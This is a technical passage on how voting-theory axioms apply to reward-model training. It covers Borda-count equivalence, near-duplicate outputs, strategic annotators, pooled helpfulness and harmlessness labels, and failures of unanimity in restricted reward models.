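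Nasipuri and colleagues used the Habermas Machine data to test reward models that score outputs with a weighted sum of their features. Such a model, trained with the usual loss, reversed 22.7% of the non-unanimous majority preferences. This figure does not estimate how often the Borda count departs from majorities, because a weighted sum cannot reproduce every ranking.

Votes on other subjects give a rough idea of how common cycles might be, but the results vary widely. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish council elections had a Condorcet winner, compared with 73.6% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service. Some of the remaining polls may have had ties instead of cycles, especially if few people voted. It is hard to say whether a panel of annotators would be more like the elections or the polls.

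*What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) measures how often voting rules violate the majority axioms. With five options and real preference data, the Borda count never violated the majority-winner axiom and violated the Condorcet axiom in 5.4% of cases, compared with 33.9% for a rule that selects the options with the most first places. These results suggest that the Borda count usually satisfies the majority axioms, but they cover committees of up to four winners as well as single winners. The reported rates also rise in steps of about 1.8 percentage points, which suggests that they are based on only a few dozen cases.

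Random rankings provide another point of comparison. Five annotators can rank three outputs in 7,776 ways:

- In 540 cases (6.9%), there is a majority cycle.
- In 780 cases (10%), the Condorcet winner ties with another output for the highest Borda score.
- In 60 cases (0.8%), another output outscores the Condorcet winner. All 60 are the five-annotator example with the outputs or annotators rearranged.

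With three annotators and four outputs, the last figure rises to about 2.1%. If people rank at random, then, small panels produce far more ties than outright reversals. Real annotators do not rank at random, and a panel split into two camps could produce the five-annotator pattern much more often.

Cycles also become more likely as the number of outputs grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under a random model of preferences with at least three annotators, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100%. This does not show that cycles are likely among the four outputs an annotator might see for one prompt. With four annotators, the paper's lower bound on the chance of a cycle reaches 50% only at about 6,400 outputs, although the true chance may be much higher. Even if poor outputs form a cycle, a better output may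 still beat them all.

Any measured rate of disagreement would depend on how the developer chose the outputs. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for four responses with diverse values, rather than drawing them in the standard way, the average share of sets that included a response expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%. Annotators have more to disagree about when the outputs vary more, so a rate measured on Community Alignment, which uses this method, would probably be higher than the rate in ordinary preference data.

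## How other outputs in the pool change the winner

In the five-annotator example, nobody ranks C first, and C comes last under the Borda count with two points. Removing C still changes the winner. B beats A by seven points to six with C in the pool, but if the developer deletes C and leaves the rest of each ranking alone, A beats B by three points to two.

The Borda count therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition in Arrow's theorem that requires the collective ranking of any two outputs to depend only on how each annotator ranks those two. Arrow kept the set of options fixed and varied how people ranked the options other than the two being compared. Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, connects Arrow's condition to deletion by treating a missing option as one that everybody ranks last. If all five annotators rank C last, A wins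 by eight points to seven.

Most other rules violate independence too, as Arrow's theorem would lead us to expect. Plurality does, because a third output can take first places away from one of the other two. Which outputs can change the result, and how they get into the pool, matters more to a developer than whether a rule violates independence.

### Adding a paraphrase

Suppose the developer starts with only A and B, and A leads by three to two. The developer then adds C, which makes the same points as B in clumsier words. The three annotators who prefer A to B also prefer A to C, the other two prefer both B and C to A, and all five prefer B to C. These are the rankings in the five-annotator example, so adding C makes B the winner. B gains five points from the addition, while A gains only three. Each further copy of this kind would add another two points to B's lead.

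Voting theorists call B and C clones, meaning that every voter ranks them next to each other. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) traces this definition to a 1987 paper by Tideman. The definition depends only on the rankings, so clones need not be paraphrases. With only three outputs, five random rankings would all place B and C next to each other about 13% of the time.

B wins here only because all five annotators agree that C, the copy, is worse. If one of them preferred C to B, A and B would tie at six points. If the annotators were evenly split between B and C, so that each of the two got half a point per annotator from that comparison, A would win 6 to 4.5.

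A copy that is just as good as the original can also change the winner, but not necessarily in favour of the output it copies. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show this with descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food. They simulate three types of annotator:

- 40% like romance best, then art, then food.
- 30% like food best, then romance, then art.
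- 30% like art best, then food, then romance.

Suppose 100 annotators rank the descriptions in this way, and the developer adds a second food description, focused on restaurants. If the annotators split evenly between the two food descriptions, the Borda scores are as follows.

| Description | Without the restaurants description | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 110 | 150 |
| Art | 100 | 170 |
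| Food | 90 | 140 |
| Restaurants | | 140 |

Art overtakes romance because 70 annotators prefer art to food, while only 40 prefer romance to food. The second food description makes these comparisons with food count twice.

Procaccia and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained reward models on 1,000 comparisons with the restaurants category and 1,000 without it. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated the annotators. The researchers chose the categories and preferences to illustrate the problem, and they say the experiment does not show how common it is in practice.

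### How much models repeat themselves

Developers usually sample the outputs for a prompt from a language model. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model often concentrates on a few kinds of answer, so the same answer can appear in several wordings. The number of versions of an answer in the pool depends on how the developer sampled the model, not just on what annotators want.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this repetition by sampling 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They compared the responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same prompt was above 0.8. Using several models may not reduce the repetition much, since the average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71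 to 0.82.

These figures probably overstate how often models repeat the same idea, since two answers to one question resemble each other partly because they share a subject. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a similarity above 0.8 in 20–32% of response pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas. Some repetition remained after they allowed for the shared subject.

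They also disputed the original study's main illustration, in which metaphors about time fell into two clusters. They found one dominant metaphor and many less common ones. One dominant metaphor is still enough to affect the Borda count. If six of ten outputs compare time to a river, most of the points that each of the other four can earn come from being ranked above the river outputs, however varied those four are.

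### Giving near-duplicates less weight

A developer can merge exact copies before training. Near-duplicates are harder to deal with, because no two of them are identical and the developer has to decide how similar is similar enough. Procaccia and colleagues propose a condition for reward models that avoids a fixed cutoff. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every pool of outputs and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a new output within ε of an existing one has only two effects:

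- The new output and the one it resembles get scores within δ of each other.
- No existing output's score changes by more than δ.

They apply the condition only when the data match the population's true preferences, since otherwise a new output might bring useful extra comparisons.

Ordinary Bradley–Terry training fails the condition. In the ideal case it orders outputs by their Borda scores, and in an example similar to the Paris one, adding an exact copy of an output changes which output has the highest Borda score. At least one score must then change by some fixed amount, however small ε is.

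They remedy this by giving each output a weight. Every possible output is treated as a point in a space where similar outputs are close together. An output's weight w is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other output in the pool. In one of their examples, the space is a square of side 1, and three outputs sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third output at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third output and its near-duplicate share the remaining 0.42.

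The weighted loss is

−Σ w(x)·w(y)·p(x,y)·log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2)·Σ w(x)·r(x)²,

where p(x,y) is the share of annotators who prefer x to y, the first sum covers all pairs of outputs, and λ sets the penalty for large scores. With equal weights, this has the same form as the ordinary loss. In general, it ranks outputs by their weighted win rate, Σ w(y)·p(x,y), in which beating an output from a crowded part of the space counts for less. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones. In the Paris experiment, adding the restaurants descriptions barely changed its scores.

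The weights do not always cancel the effect of a paraphrase. In the five-annotator example, suppose A has a weight of one half, and B and C have a quarter each. If annotators were evenly split between B and C, A's weighted win rate would be 0.55 and B's would be 0.45, the same as without C. But all five annotators prefer B to C, which raises B's rate to 0.575, so B still wins.

This does not contradict the theorem. The theorem assumes that each annotator's scores for two outputs get closer as the outputs get closer, and that annotators choose between them with Bradley–Terry noise. Annotators will then split almost evenly between two outputs that are close enough. A paraphrase that everyone finds clumsier is not close enough to the original for this to hold, even if the two are very close by some similarity measure.

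The method therefore depends on how the developer measures similarity. Two medical answers that differ only in a decimal point may have similar embeddings, although one recommends ten times the dose. Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that embeddings can also make answers with different ideas look alike. Halpern and colleagues explain that the developer has to specify which outputs count as close, instead of having to detect duplicates.

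The developer must also choose the space of possible outputs. Procaccia and colleagues tried two versions in the Paris experiment, and the scores were stable in both. But they acknowledge that the larger one may include many points that don't represent reasonable answers. An incoherent output may have few close neighbours and so receive a large weight, which would make beating it count unusually heavily.

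With fixed weights, weighted win rates still satisfy Young's axioms of consistency, faithfulness and cancellation, but not neutrality, because swapping the names of two outputs with different weights can change the result. A developer might accept this because the weights depend on the outputs' content, which the rankings do not record.

A different voting rule would not necessarily solve the problem. Delemazure proves that, with four or more options, three rules immune to perfect clones can each fail when even a tiny share of voters rank another option between the clones. Halpern and colleagues report a similar limitation for maximal lotteries, which choose among outputs at random.

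### Ranking strategically

Annotators can also use C to change the result. Suppose A's three supporters realise that B is the main rival and report ACB instead of their true ranking, ABC. The totals become A 6, C 5 and B 4, so A wins. A would also win if only two of the three did this.

This could backfire. If B's two supporters expect it, they can report CBA instead of BCA, because they prefer C to A. C then wins with seven points, against six for A and two for B. All five annotators prefer B to C, and A's supporters end up with their last choice.

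Siththaranjan and colleagues note that reward-model training gives annotators a similar incentive, because it orders outputs as the Borda count does. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who misreport their preferences to influence the final model's behavior. It shows that in the worst case, a single such annotator can make the result of one existing training method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

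Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if a method never lets an annotator gain by misreporting, then in the worst case it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, where k is the number of annotators. Their method estimates each annotator's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature. Under further assumptions, the method leaves only a small incentive to misreport, and its result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow.

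These arguments are theoretical and do not show that annotators misreport in practice. To gain by misreporting, A's supporters would need to know that A and B are the leading outputs, and roughly how the other annotators will rank them. Someone who judges a few new outputs alone will rarely know this. If annotators see only one pair at a time, the strategy requires some of A's supporters to choose C over B in a comparison that doesn't include A.

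A person with a political aim needs much less information. On every prompt, they could choose the output that favours their side, even when they think the other is better written or more accurate. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention such systematic misreporting as a possible problem.

Switching to ratings would probably make this worse. With only two outputs, nobody can gain by reversing their ranking under majority rule, but Maskin points out that people can still gain by exaggerating their ratings.

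### Why an output in between may matter

Maskin defends the Borda count by arguing that independence of irrelevant alternatives is too strict, because it forces a rule to ignore evidence about how strongly people prefer one option to another. In his example, 45% of voters rank X over Z over Y, and 55% rank Y over X over Z. He gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third, which is one more point per voter than each option's usual Borda score and so does not affect the order. He then changes only where the first group ranks Z.

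| Ranking of the 45% | Ranking of the 55% | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZY | YXZ | 245 | 210 | 145 |
| XYZ | YXZ | 245 | 255 | 100 |

X wins in the first case and Y in the second, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Independence forbids this. But in the first case, the 45% rank another option between X and Y, which suggests that they prefer X to Y more strongly. On Maskin's view, a rule should be allowed to take that into account.

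This inference assumes exchangeability. Suppose someone choosing a voting rule does not know how much a given person values X, Y and Z. Exchangeability means that switching the options' names does not change how likely any combination of utilities is. For example, if the person's three utilities are 10, 6 and 0, each option is equally likely to have each of these values.

Suppose outputs X, Y and Z have utilities of 0, 6 and 10, in some order. The utilities of X and Y differ by 10 if Z is between them, by 4 if Z is below both, and by 6 if Z is above both. For any three distinct utilities, the difference is largest when Z is in between, so it is also largest on average when the utilities are unknown.

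With three options, exchangeability supports the Borda count's two-to-one ratio. When Z is not between X and Y, it is equally likely to be above or below them, so the average difference between X and Y in the example is (4 + 6)/2 = 5, half the difference when Z is between them. The ratio is the same for any three values. But exchangeability alone does not show that the steps between ranks are equal, because people may care much more about the gap between their first and second choices than about the gap between their second and last.

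### Maskin's theorem

Maskin replaces independence with a weaker axiom, modified independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires the collective ranking of A and B to be the same in two profiles if each annotator ranks A and B in the same order in both and places the same number of outputs between them. Moving C from below both outputs to above both therefore cannot affect the collective ranking of A and B, but moving C between them can.

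He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this axiom together with several weaker conditions. The rule must:

- rank the outputs for every possible profile;
- treat annotators alike, and treat outputs alike;
- respond positively when an output gains support, which breaks a tie in its favour;
- put an output first for a combined population if every separate group has the same strict ranking, with that output first;
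- be continuous, so that small changes in the shares of annotators holding each ranking cannot reverse a strict preference.

The condition on combined groups is much weaker than Young's consistency. Maskin finds that almost every familiar rule satisfies it, including several that always choose a Condorcet winner. Maskin's conditions don't include cancellation either, so someone who rejects Young's consistency or cancellation still has to consider Maskin's argument.

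That argument is short for the five-annotator example. Suppose a third of a population ranks ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB. By symmetry, A and B must tie. Now let everyone with the ranking CAB switch to ABC. They still place A immediately above B, so under the modified axiom A and B still tie. The population is now two-thirds ABC and one-third BCA. If some of the ABC annotators switch to BCA, B gains support and must move ahead of A. In the five-annotator example, only 60% rank ABC, so B must finish ahead of A. This part of the proof does not use the condition on combined groups or continuity.

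Maskin's theorem is narrower than Young's. It covers rules that rank all the options, and it assumes an infinitely large population, so only the share of voters with each ranking matters. Maskin leaves open whether the theorem extends to a finite number of voters, and whether a similar result holds in general for rules that only choose a winner.

The argument from intensity also does not show that different people's preferences are equally strong. Exchangeability concerns one person's utilities, but the Borda count lets one annotator who ranks A two places above B offset two who rank B one place above A. Maskin notes that none of his axioms mentions comparisons between people, and that this trade-off follows from combining the axioms. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that the Pell Grant matters either more or less to low-income students than its Borda score suggests.

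### When the output in between is a near-duplicate

Exchangeability is hard to accept for a pool that contains near-duplicates. If C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B, its utility is always close to B's and may be far from A's. An annotator who prefers B to A ranks C between them, and one who prefers A to B ranks C below both. C's position shows which of A and B the annotator prefers, but not by how much.

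For example, suppose the annotators have these utilities, measured on a common scale.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of A's three supporters | 9 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Each of B's two supporters | 5 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

B's supporters barely prefer it to A, but each gives it a two-point lead because they rank the paraphrase between the two. A's supporters each prefer A by seven units but give it a lead of only one point, and B wins. Anyone who infers a stronger preference from an output in between would wrongly conclude that B's supporters have the stronger preference. In percentile terms, the paraphrase places A further below B for B's supporters without making A any worse.

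A possible reply is Maskin's argument that people who choose a voting rule well before they use it do not yet know which options they will apply it to. A developer who adopts one procedure for thousands of prompts does not know in advance whether C will resemble B, A or neither. If every possibility is equally likely, exchangeability holds from the developer's point of view at that stage, even though it fails for particular prompts.

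This is a good defence of the Borda count for a developer who will never look at the outputs. But once the outputs exist, the developer can check which ones are alike. A developer who finds that C is a paraphrase of B has a reason to stop treating C's position as evidence of how strong an annotator's preference is, just as they would have a reason to discount an annotator's ranking if they learned that the annotator had misread B.

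Errors may not even out across prompts either. A model's near-duplicate outputs will often be versions of its most common answer. If annotators agree on which version is best, that version gains points from being ranked above the others. The Borda count may then repeatedly rank the model's usual answer above a less common one that most annotators prefer.

Maskin's argument is more convincing when the developer chooses outputs that differ in substance, as in Meta's Community Alignment dataset. Suppose an annotator ranks three replies to a grieving person, one offering religious comfort, one practical help and one a list of books about grief. Ranking the practical reply between the other two gives more information about the annotator's preferences than ranking a paraphrase there. It doesn't show that the gap between the top and bottom replies is twice as large as the gap between neighbouring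 ones, but counting it as larger is a reasonable guess.

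## Does reward-model training keep the axioms?

Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores to predict, as well as possible, which outputs annotators chose, not by adding up Borda points. Under ideal conditions, this ranks the outputs in the same order as the Borda count, so choosing the highest-scoring output satisfies all four of Young's axioms. Real training departs from these conditions in several ways, which can violate different axioms.

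### Why the loss leads to Borda scores

Take a single prompt, and suppose that every pair of outputs is compared equally often. Let P(x,y) be the exact share of annotators who prefer x to y, and let the reward model give each output any score it likes. The Bradley–Terry loss is then

L(r) = −Σ P(x,y)·log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different outputs. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For output x, this gives

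Σ P(x,y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)),

with both sums over the other outputs y. The left side is x's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. The right side is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict for x. Training therefore has to get each output's total right, although it may get individual comparisons wrong.

Adding one half to both sides, for x's comparison with itself, turns the right side into f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(y)) over all the outputs y. The function f is the same for every output and increases with t, so an output with a higher Borda score must have a higher r. This completes Halpern and colleagues' proof.

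The equation is much older than reward models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who rated chess players in the 1920s, and report that Bradley and Terry, and separately Ford, rediscovered it. All four assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was correct, so that each option had a true score. Anderson and co-authors came closest to the modern statement in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to reward models trained on people who disagree. The proof doesn't assume that true scores exist, so the best-fitting scores follow the Borda count even if no set of scores can reproduce the annotators' choices.

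The five-annotator example is such a case. If A's score is set to 0, the loss is lowest when B's score is about 0.30 and C's is about −1.24, so B comes first.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first output | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42.4% |
| B over C | 100% | 82.4% |
| C over A | 40% | 22.4% |

The prediction is 17.6 percentage points too low in every row. The errors form a cycle because one score per output cannot represent a cycle. Young's proof removes a very similar cycle by subtracting 5/3 from each of these margins, which for five annotators is 16.7 percentage points. The two figures differ slightly because Young's method fits the margins by least squares, while training fits probabilities through the logistic function.

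With only one annotator, there is no disagreement, so the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow and has no minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the scores finite by adding a small penalty on their squares. The proof still works because the penalty only adds another term that increases with r(x). The annotator's first choice then gets the highest score, as faithfulness requires.

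Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a reward model. Shirali and colleagues show that, with enough data, DPO still favours the outputs with the highest Borda scores, raising their probability by the largest factor.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the equivalence in a simulation. Each output was a number *a* between 0 and 1. Outputs below 0.8 had utility *a*. Outputs from 0.8 upwards had utility 2*a* or 0 with equal probability, so their average utility was still *a*. Under the Borda count, outputs just below 0.8 have a win rate of about 90%, while those from 0.8 upwards have a win rate of only 45–55%. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from average utility, even though the model had to learn a function instead of storing a separate score for each output.

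### When some outputs appear more often

Developers rarely compare every pair equally often. Suppose they draw both outputs in each comparison from a pool in which output y has share w(y). The same proof then shows that training orders outputs by the weighted win rate Σ w(y)·P(x,y), where P(x,x) is one half. An output's score therefore depends on which outputs it is usually compared with.

In the five-annotator example, B's weighted win rate minus A's is 0.5·w(C) − 0.1. B wins if C makes up more than a fifth of the pool and A wins if it makes up less, even though the annotators' rankings are the same in both cases. A developer who samples C rarely, perhaps because the language model seldom writes it, will get A, the majority's favourite.

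Shirali and colleagues give an example where a much smaller change is enough. Two equally common types of user assign these utilities to three outputs and choose between them with Bradley–Terry noise.

| | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |

The first two outputs appear equally often. When the third makes up 2% of the pool, training ranks the second output above the first. At 4%, the order reverses, although the second output's average utility is still 5 and the first's is 4.5. In their analysis of the Pew survey on electric vehicles, shifting the frequencies of rival answers by a total of 20 percentage points also changed which answer the Borda count ranked first. More data would not help, because the order depends on the sampling frequencies even when the developer knows every P(x,y) exactly.

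Unequal shares violate neutrality, as do the weights that Procaccia and colleagues use against near-duplicates. The other three axioms still hold as long as all annotators compare outputs from the same pool.

### When different groups see different pairs

Consistency can fail when groups of annotators see different pairs. Suppose two groups of 50 people judge three outputs, A, B and C. Each person makes one comparison, and nobody compares A with B directly.

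| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to C | 9 of 10 (90%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Prefer B to C | 32 of 40 (80%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 37 of 50 (74%) |
| Output with the highest score | A | A | B |

Because A and B are each compared only with C, the fitted scores match these percentages exactly. A scores higher than B within each group but lower when the developer pools the data, because most of A's comparisons come from the second group, which likes C more, while most of B's come from the first. The reward model can't correct for this imbalance because it has no information about it, so it ranks A below B.

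The result may even reverse a unanimous preference. The answers could come from two groups in which everyone prefers A to B. In the first, 80% rank ABC, 10% ACB and 10% CAB. In the second, 50% rank ABC, 10% ACB and 40% CAB.

Cancellation can fail in a similar way. If half the annotators rank ABC and half rank CBA, every pair is tied. But if the first half compare only A with B, and the second half only B with C, then B loses every comparison the developer sees.

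Assigning pairs to annotators at random prevents both problems, except when they arise by chance. If the data already exist, the developer can give the two groups equal weight within each pair. A's win rate over C is then 75% and B's is 65%, so A wins. This correction requires a record of which group gave each answer, and anonymous datasets have none.

### Pooling helpfulness and harmlessness labels

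In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling on reward models, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators judged about half of its comparisons by which output was more helpful and honest, and the rest by which was less harmful. The labels given to the reward model do not include the standard used. The researchers trained one model on each half of the dataset and one on the whole.

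They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful answer.

| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness alone did no better than chance at judging which of two ordinary answers was more helpful. The combined model recovered most of that ability but preferred the harmful answer on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the Borda count, which lets an answer's helpfulness offset its harmfulness.

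The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the Borda count, because another way of combining the labels might also have produced a figure between the two extremes. Nor does it test consistency, which would require the combined model to prefer the safe answer on every prompt where the helpful and harmless models both do. The figures imply that both did on at least 43.9% of the prompts, but only the results for each prompt could show whether the combined model did too.

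The researchers reduced the problem by training a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, then judging answers by the bottom of the range. An answer that does well by one standard and badly by the other has a wide range, so it gets a low score. The best version preferred the harmful answer in 13.4% of cases and agreed with annotators about helpfulness 66.2% of the time.

### When annotators rank only their favourites

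Annotators may rank their top few outputs and leave the rest in no particular order. Terzopoulou and Endriss (2021), in *The Borda class*, study how to extend the Borda count to such rankings. They assume that an annotator likes every unranked output less than every ranked one. If an annotator ranks k of K outputs, the ranked ones earn K−1 points, K−2 and so on, as usual. The unranked ones all earn the same, and three rules differ over how much:

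- Pessimistic Borda gives them 0 points, as if each were last.
- Optimistic Borda gives them K−k−1, as if each were next in line.
- Averaged Borda gives them (K−k−1)/2, the average of the places that remain.

Terzopoulou and Endriss point out that the three rules can choose different winners even with three annotators and four outputs. This happens, for example, if one annotator names only B, another ranks only A and B, with A first, and a third ranks all four in the order C, D, A, B.

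| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Optimistic | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | A and C |
| Averaged | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | A and B |

Of the pessimistic, optimistic and averaged versions of Borda, only the averaged one satisfies Young's cancellation axiom, which requires equal scores when every pair of outputs is tied. Suppose two annotators name only A, a third ranks BCA and a fourth ranks CBA. A ties with B and with C, two annotators to two, and B ties with C because the two annotators who rank them disagree. If first place earns 2 points and second place earns 1, A has 4 points, while B and C have 3 + 2u each, where u is the score for an unranked output. The scores are equal only if u is one half, as under averaged Borda. The pessimistic rule would choose A, and the optimistic rule would choose B and C. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that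 averaged Borda is the only rule for such incomplete rankings that satisfies neutrality, consistency, cancellation and a monotonicity condition, under which moving an output up a ranking helps it.

The pessimistic rule also rewards annotators for stopping early. In another of the paper's examples, four annotators name only A, while five rank all four outputs and put A last. A loses every head-to-head comparison but wins under the pessimistic rule, with 12 points to each rival's 10. Under averaged Borda, each rival gets 14 points and A still gets 12.

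Reward-model training need not follow any of these three rules. When a developer splits a partial ranking into pairwise comparisons, two unranked outputs produce no comparison, so some pairs have more data than others. For the three annotators in the table, the usual loss puts A slightly ahead of B instead of tying them. The developer can recover averaged Borda by entering each unranked pair as a tie, with half a win for each output. Every pair then has the same number of comparisons, so the proof of the equivalence applies again.

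If annotators only pick a favourite, as in Meta's Community Alignment dataset, and the developer records each pick as a win over every other output, training orders the outputs by plurality. Let n(x) be the number of annotators who pick x. Then x and y are compared n(x) + n(y) times, and x wins n(x) of those comparisons. Scores of r(x) = log n(x) fit these win rates exactly, and they rank the outputs by number of picks.

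This changes the result for the five annotators. If they rank all three outputs, the reward model scores B highest. If the developer asks the same people only for their favourite, the model scores A highest, with a lead of log(3/2), about 0.41. Cancellation is the axiom that fails, as it always does under plurality.

### When one formula has to score every output

A reward model calculates all its scores with one set of parameters instead of storing a separate score for each output. This lets it score outputs that nobody has judged, but the model may not be flexible enough to produce the Borda order.

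The simplest restricted reward is linear, a weighted sum of an output's features. Nasipuri and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three outputs at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A linear reward can only rank them from left to right or from right to left, so it cannot produce the other four possible rankings. Suppose the positions stand for a short, a medium and a long answer, and the only annotator likes the medium one best, then the long one, then the short one. The loss is lowest with a positive weight on length, about 0.76, so the long answer wins. This violates faithfulness. It also violates neutrality, since the long answer would also win if the annotator had put it first and the medium one second.

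One might blame this on a poor choice of features. Ge and colleagues rule out that explanation by assuming that a weighted sum can represent each annotator's own ranking. They prove that the fitted reward can still reverse a unanimous preference, under the Bradley–Terry loss and many others. (Nasipuri and colleagues note an incorrect value in the proof, which can be corrected without changing the result.)

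Their example uses two features, which could be detail and politeness. Output A has 2 units of detail and 1 of politeness, B has 1 of each, and C has neither. Suppose two-thirds of the annotators give detail a weight of 1 and politeness a weight of 3, so they rank ABC. The other third dislike detail and ignore politeness, so they rank CBA. The best-fitting scores are 0.94 for A, 0.47 for B and 0 for C. A weight of 0.47 on detail and 0 on politeness produces these scores.

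Suppose we now add a near-copy of each output. The copy of C has slightly less detail than C and slightly more politeness, with the gain in politeness half the size of the loss in detail. The majority prefer the copy to C because they care more about politeness, and the minority prefer it because it has less detail. But the fitted reward ranks C higher, because it increases with detail and does not depend on politeness. The unanimous comparison hardly affects the fit because the two outputs are so similar, whereas the disputed comparisons involve large differences in detail.

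*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that if training limits the size of the weights, the learned order can differ from the annotator's ranking even when there is only one annotator. Suppose A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.01, 0.01), and the annotator's weights are 0.5 and 1. The annotator's utilities are 0.5 for A, 0 for B and 0.005 for C, so the ranking is ACB. If the fitted weights must have a total length of 1, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, because that separates A from B and C. C then scores about −0.01, just below B, and the learned order is ABC.

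A still comes first, so Young's faithfulness axiom holds, and only the version for full rankings fails. But this depends on the direction of the annotator's tastes. If the lone annotator has exactly opposite weights and ranks the outputs BCA, the fitted weights also reverse, and the learned order is CBA. B, the annotator's first choice, comes second, so Young's axiom fails as well.

When annotators disagree, the weights need no explicit limit. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that large weights make the model confident about disputed comparisons, where any confident prediction will be wrong for some annotators. The loss penalizes these errors, which keeps the weights small.

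### Adding a tied group can change the winner

Linear rewards can also violate consistency, even when every annotator compares every pair. Suppose four outputs have these features: A (2, 2), B (2, 0), C (1, −1) and D (0, 1).

| Group | Rankings | Output with the highest fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| First ten annotators | 4 ABCD, 5 BACD, 1 DCBA | B, by 0.03 |
| Second ten annotators | 5 ABCD, 5 DCBA | All four tie |
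| All twenty | 9 ABCD, 5 BACD, 6 DCBA | A, by 0.01 |

A weighted sum of the features can represent each of these rankings. Since B wins in the first group and all four outputs tie for first in the second, consistency requires B to win overall. The Borda count chooses B, by 39 points to 37, but the linear reward is highest for A.

The second group is evenly split on every pair, so it pulls the predicted probabilities towards 50%. If each output had its own free score, this would shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order. But with only two weights for four outputs, the model cannot fit every output's total, and the compromise that fits best changes when the gaps shrink. The margins here are tiny, so the example shows only that a violation is possible.

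Training is more likely to keep cancellation. If every pair is tied, the loss for each pair is lowest when its two outputs have equal scores. Any reward model that can give all outputs the same score can therefore minimize the loss for every pair at once, however restricted it is in other ways.

### Whether a more flexible model helps

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can also fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters. Three annotators and two features are enough for unanimity to fail. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, which today's language models use.

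The number of outputs in the construction grows with the flexibility of the model. A polynomial of degree 2 needs 8 outputs, and one of degree 10 needs 112. For any fixed list of outputs with different features, a flexible enough model can set each output's score independently, and unanimity holds again. These theorems therefore matter little to a developer with four outputs and one prompt. But a reward model has to score outputs for a huge number of prompts with the same parameters, so it can never set every score independently.

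These failures may matter more when the "annotators" are written principles. Hollender and Kraiczy consider training in which each principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, in effect serves as a voter. Two or three principles often favor the same answer, while large groups of people are rarely unanimous. With helpfulness and harmlessness as the principles, violating unanimity means the reward model gives a higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic.

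Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that more flexibility also exposes more disagreement. They divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from treating different outputs as the same, and the other from conflicts between comparisons that no set of scores can fit. Suppose two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A model that cannot tell A from C has to score them equally, even though most annotators prefer C. A model that distinguishes all three can score them differently, but no set of scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A.

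In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues found that richer representations reduced the first part of the loss and increased the second. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size. With unlimited data and no limit on how the model turns features into scores, a richer representation can always reproduce the scores of a coarser one, so the lowest possible total cannot rise. In the example, the best scores are equal for all three outputs under both representations, and the total loss is the same. Where the total did rise in the tests, limited data or imperfect training is the more likely cause, so the results should not be read as a reason to hide disagreement from the model.

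### Restoring unanimity

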